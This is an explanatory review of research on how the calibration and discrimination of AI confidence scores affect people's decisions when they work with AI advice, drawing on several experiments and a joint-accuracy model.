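A second AI is right 75% of the time, but its separation is only 0.25 (an AUROC of 0.57). Its joint accuracy with the same person is 0.754. The person overrules it on 14% of the questions, where it would have been right 67% of the time anyway. The less accurate AI is therefore the better assistant by six percentage points. The result depends on how good the person is:

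| Person's own accuracy | With the 70% AI, d = 1.5 | With the 75% AI, d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 71% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 81% | 75% |
| 90% | 92% | 90% |

A person who can only guess among four options rarely has a better answer than the AI's, even when the AI's answer is doubtful. They should nearly always follow the AI, so its accuracy is almost all that matters.

### What the model assumes about the person

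Suppose an AI becomes overconfident, with the log-odds of every confidence score rising by the same amount. Its separation d stays the same, the switch-point rises by that amount, and joint accuracy doesn't change. Calibration can't matter in this model, because the model assumes that the person knows how likely the AI is to be right at each confidence level. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that real people aren't ideal observers and describe their results as an upper bound.

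Without that assumption, joint accuracy can be lower. If the 70% AI is calibrated, the switch-point for a person who is right 70% of the time is 70% confidence. Suppose 1.5 is added to the log-odds of every score, so that answers with a 70% chance of being right carry 91% confidence. A person who knows this moves the switch-point to 91% and still reaches 81% joint accuracy. A person who takes the scores at face value accepts too many answers and reaches 78%. If the log-odds rise by 3 instead, so that 70% becomes 98%, the second person's joint accuracy falls to 72%. That person would do better with the 75% AI, provided its scores were calibrated.

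In the model, the person is also as accurate on questions where the AI is unsure as on any others. But questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. If the person were right on only half of the questions below the switch-point, joint accuracy would be 74% instead of 81%. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that once the two's errors overlap too much, no rule based on confidence can beat the better of them working alone. Their general point is sound, but their formula for team accuracy is flawed. For a person and an AI who are each right 70% of the time and err independently, it gives 93%. Both would be wrong on 9% of the questions, so choosing between their answers can't give more than 91%. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together beat the better of the two in only 30% of cases.

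### The dot-colour experiment

Li and Steyvers tested their model on 110 people recruited online. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched a three-second animation of moving dots in four colours and judged which colour was the most common. They rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then revise their own answer. The correct answer appeared at the end of every round, so participants could learn how far to trust the AI's confidence.

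Each participant worked with one of five AIs. The last row of the table shows the formula's result for each group's average accuracy before advice.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% | 55% |
| AI's type 2 AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| People before advice | 57% | 55% | 53% | 53% | 57% |
| People after advice | 67% | 69% | 73% | 78% | 78% |
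| Formula | 66% | 71% | 75% | 82% | 78% |

Among the four AIs with 66% accuracy, better discrimination led to better final answers. Raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.99 roughly doubled the odds of a correct final answer, after controlling for whether the first answer was right. It also raised final accuracy by about ten percentage points relative to the better of the person and the AI.

The predicted reversal also appeared. People with AI E, which was right only 55% of the time, did better than people with A, B or C. The odds of a correct final answer were 0.49 times as high with A as with E, 0.56 times as high with B and 0.74 times as high with C. All three differences were statistically significant.

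People came close to the formula's values but mostly fell slightly short. The true ceiling is higher than those values, because participants could also consider how sure they were of each answer, which the formula leaves out. The groups had only 21 to 23 people each. An AUROC of 0.99 is also far better than current language models usually achieve. The experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often it would with real systems.

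### Learning what the numbers are worth

A later experiment, reported in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), tested the assumption about the person directly. In it, 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI's answer was right. The task again involved coloured dots, but the colours were equally common, so participants could rely only on the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each judgement whether they had been correct.

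| Confidence scores | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 rounds | People's accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence within 50 rounds. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of participants never got reliably above chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

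This supports the 2025 model under favourable conditions. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time, and the feedback was immediate. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or absent.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens without feedback. They asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its average confidence matched its accuracy, by 7.2 when it was overconfident and by 6.5 when it was underconfident. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem.

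The researchers then repeated the experiment with 126 new people. They told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but the gains were hardly better, at 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one. Participants had also lost trust in the AI's answers, although their accuracy hadn't changed, and rejected too many good ones. People who are warned that an AI is overconfident still don't know how often it is right when it gives a score of 80%, and ten examples may be too few to learn this.

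In this study, "well calibrated" means only that average confidence equalled average accuracy. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the average.

### Does calibration change what people do?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found almost no effect of calibration. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the estimated chance that a borrower would repay. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

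The researchers recalibrated the forecasts by isotonic regression, which reduced ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. People's trust in the system didn't change significantly, and their actions followed the forecasts about as closely as before.

A different change did have an effect. According to prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A common formula for this is

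w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

The researchers used γ = 0.71, at which a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. To cancel this distortion, they exaggerated the calibrated probabilities, showing roughly 90% when the real chance was about 80%. People's actions then correlated more strongly with the forecasts in both experiments.

The lack of an effect from calibration alone isn't very surprising. Recalibration barely changed the order of the forecasts, and the original errors were modest, so people who mainly notice whether a number is high or low would act much the same either way. Only 30 or 35 people saw each version of the forecasts, too few to rule out a small effect. More importantly, the study measured how closely people followed the forecasts, not whether they made better decisions. Following a forecast more closely helps only if people were giving it too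 little weight.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to advice, then adjusted the AI's stated confidence to improve their final answers. They tested this on four tasks with images, text and tables, and found that making a well-calibrated AI look more confident than it was could raise people's accuracy. The exaggeration corrects for people's underuse of good advice, but it would worsen overreliance among people who already trust the AI too much.

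### When the AI changes people's confidence in themselves

The person's side of the comparison can also shift. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so on average it was close to calibrated. The people were right 64% of the time.

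People's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's while they worked with it. The gap between the two shrank by 0.42 standard deviations, and when people worked alone again, it was still 0.30 smaller than at the start. Their accuracy didn't change. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to it made their calibration worse. Before they worked with the AI, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but by the last stage the correlation was almost zero (0.03).

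Feedback after each prediction weakened the drift, and with feedback the change was no longer statistically significant once the AI was gone. The study had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may explain some of the rise in confidence.

In Li and Steyvers's model, small errors of this kind lower joint accuracy only slightly. If the person who is right 70% of the time and works with the calibrated 70% AI believes they are right 80% of the time, they set the switch-point too high, but joint accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. If they believe they are right 90% of the time, it falls by about three points. In the income experiment, people with worse calibration made less accurate final decisions, but the correlation was weak (−0.22) when the AI only gave advice. It was stronger (−0.43) when a fixed rule always chose the more confident answer, the person's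 or the AI's.

The same drift can also be useful. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preregistered study from November 2026, asked 300 novices for the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Participants judged 100 cells with feedback, then 100 with an AI's prediction shown after each judgment, and finally 180 with neither feedback nor predictions. The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

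| What participants saw | AI's reliability term | People's reliability term, before | People's reliability term, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | about the same |
| Categories only | none | 0.067 | about the same |

Only the miscalibrated display improved people's calibration. The novices were correct about 70% of the time, yet they gave probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90% in nearly half of their judgements. The recalibrated AI gave such extreme probabilities for over 80% of the cells, so people who saw it were not shown an example of caution. The miscalibrated display gave more cautious probabilities, and participants who saw it became more cautious themselves. When they said 90% before seeing it, the cell was a blast roughly two thirds of the time. Afterwards, it was a blast a little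 over three quarters of the time.

People in this group copied the AI's general level of certainty but did not learn which cells deserved more doubt. Their resolution rose slightly, but not clearly more than in the other two groups, and accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three. People in the income study also copied the AI's certainty, but with the opposite result, because the AI's confidence there was further from what most people's accuracy justified.

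The blood-cell study measured people's judgements after the AI was removed, so it doesn't show that a cautious display improves decisions while people are using the AI. The paper notes that Vodrahalli and colleagues found the reverse for assisted decisions. It also argues that a display adjusted for teaching should be disclosed as such and that the calibrated probability should remain available.

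### Calibrated scores that don't fit the person's own information

An AI can be calibrated overall and still mislead a sensible user. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of card pile, one with 80% red cards and the other with 40%, and an AI always states a 60% chance of red. The AI is calibrated because 60% of the cards are red on average. But if the cards a person sees make red look more likely in the 40% piles, the person will be most confident in red when both they and the AI should doubt it.

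Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with a card game and 703 participants. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers controlled which cards each group saw. When a participant's first guess was wrong, the AI's help led to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two groups where the person's and the AI's confidence were well aligned than in the third. This may be partly because the AI disagreed with people less often in the third group, so it had fewer chances to correct them. Recalibrating the AI separately for different levels of the person's confidence improved results in that group by only about two points.

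A good fit should also make it easier to learn to make decisions with an AI's help. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that without it, learning gets harder as the number of combinations of the person's confidence and the AI's grows. If the person has five levels of confidence and the AI has ten, there are 50 combinations to learn. With a perfect fit, the person only needs to learn one cutoff on the AI's confidence for each of their own five levels.

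### Feedback, experience and stakes

Feedback explains much of the apparent disagreement between these studies. People who saw the right answer after every round learned to correct for a miscalibrated AI, and discrimination then limited how well they could do. People who got no feedback mostly trusted the scores as shown, and they lost about 40% of the benefit of the advice when the scores were off by an average of ten points. A reviewer who rarely learns whether an accepted answer was right is more like the people who got no feedback, so calibrating the scores before showing them is the safer choice. Doing so also reduces discrimination little or not at all.

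Li and Steyvers varied discrimination in one experiment and calibration in the other. An experiment that varied both, with and without feedback, would show how much discrimination helps people who misread the scores.

Nearly all the participants were novices who worked for a single session. A mistake cost them a few pence or cents, or slightly lowered their chance of a $4 bonus. Experienced reviewers may know better when to trust themselves, but they may also have fixed habits. People may also be more cautious when an error could harm a patient. Most of these experiments showed only an answer and a number, whereas language models usually explain their answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI teammates, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, and the effect of confidence depended substantially on the quality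 of the explanation.

Accurate systems also give people fewer errors to learn from. In the 50 rounds of *Learning to Trust*, participants saw about 25 wrong answers. A reviewer whose AI is right 97% of the time would have to check more than 800 answers to see that many.
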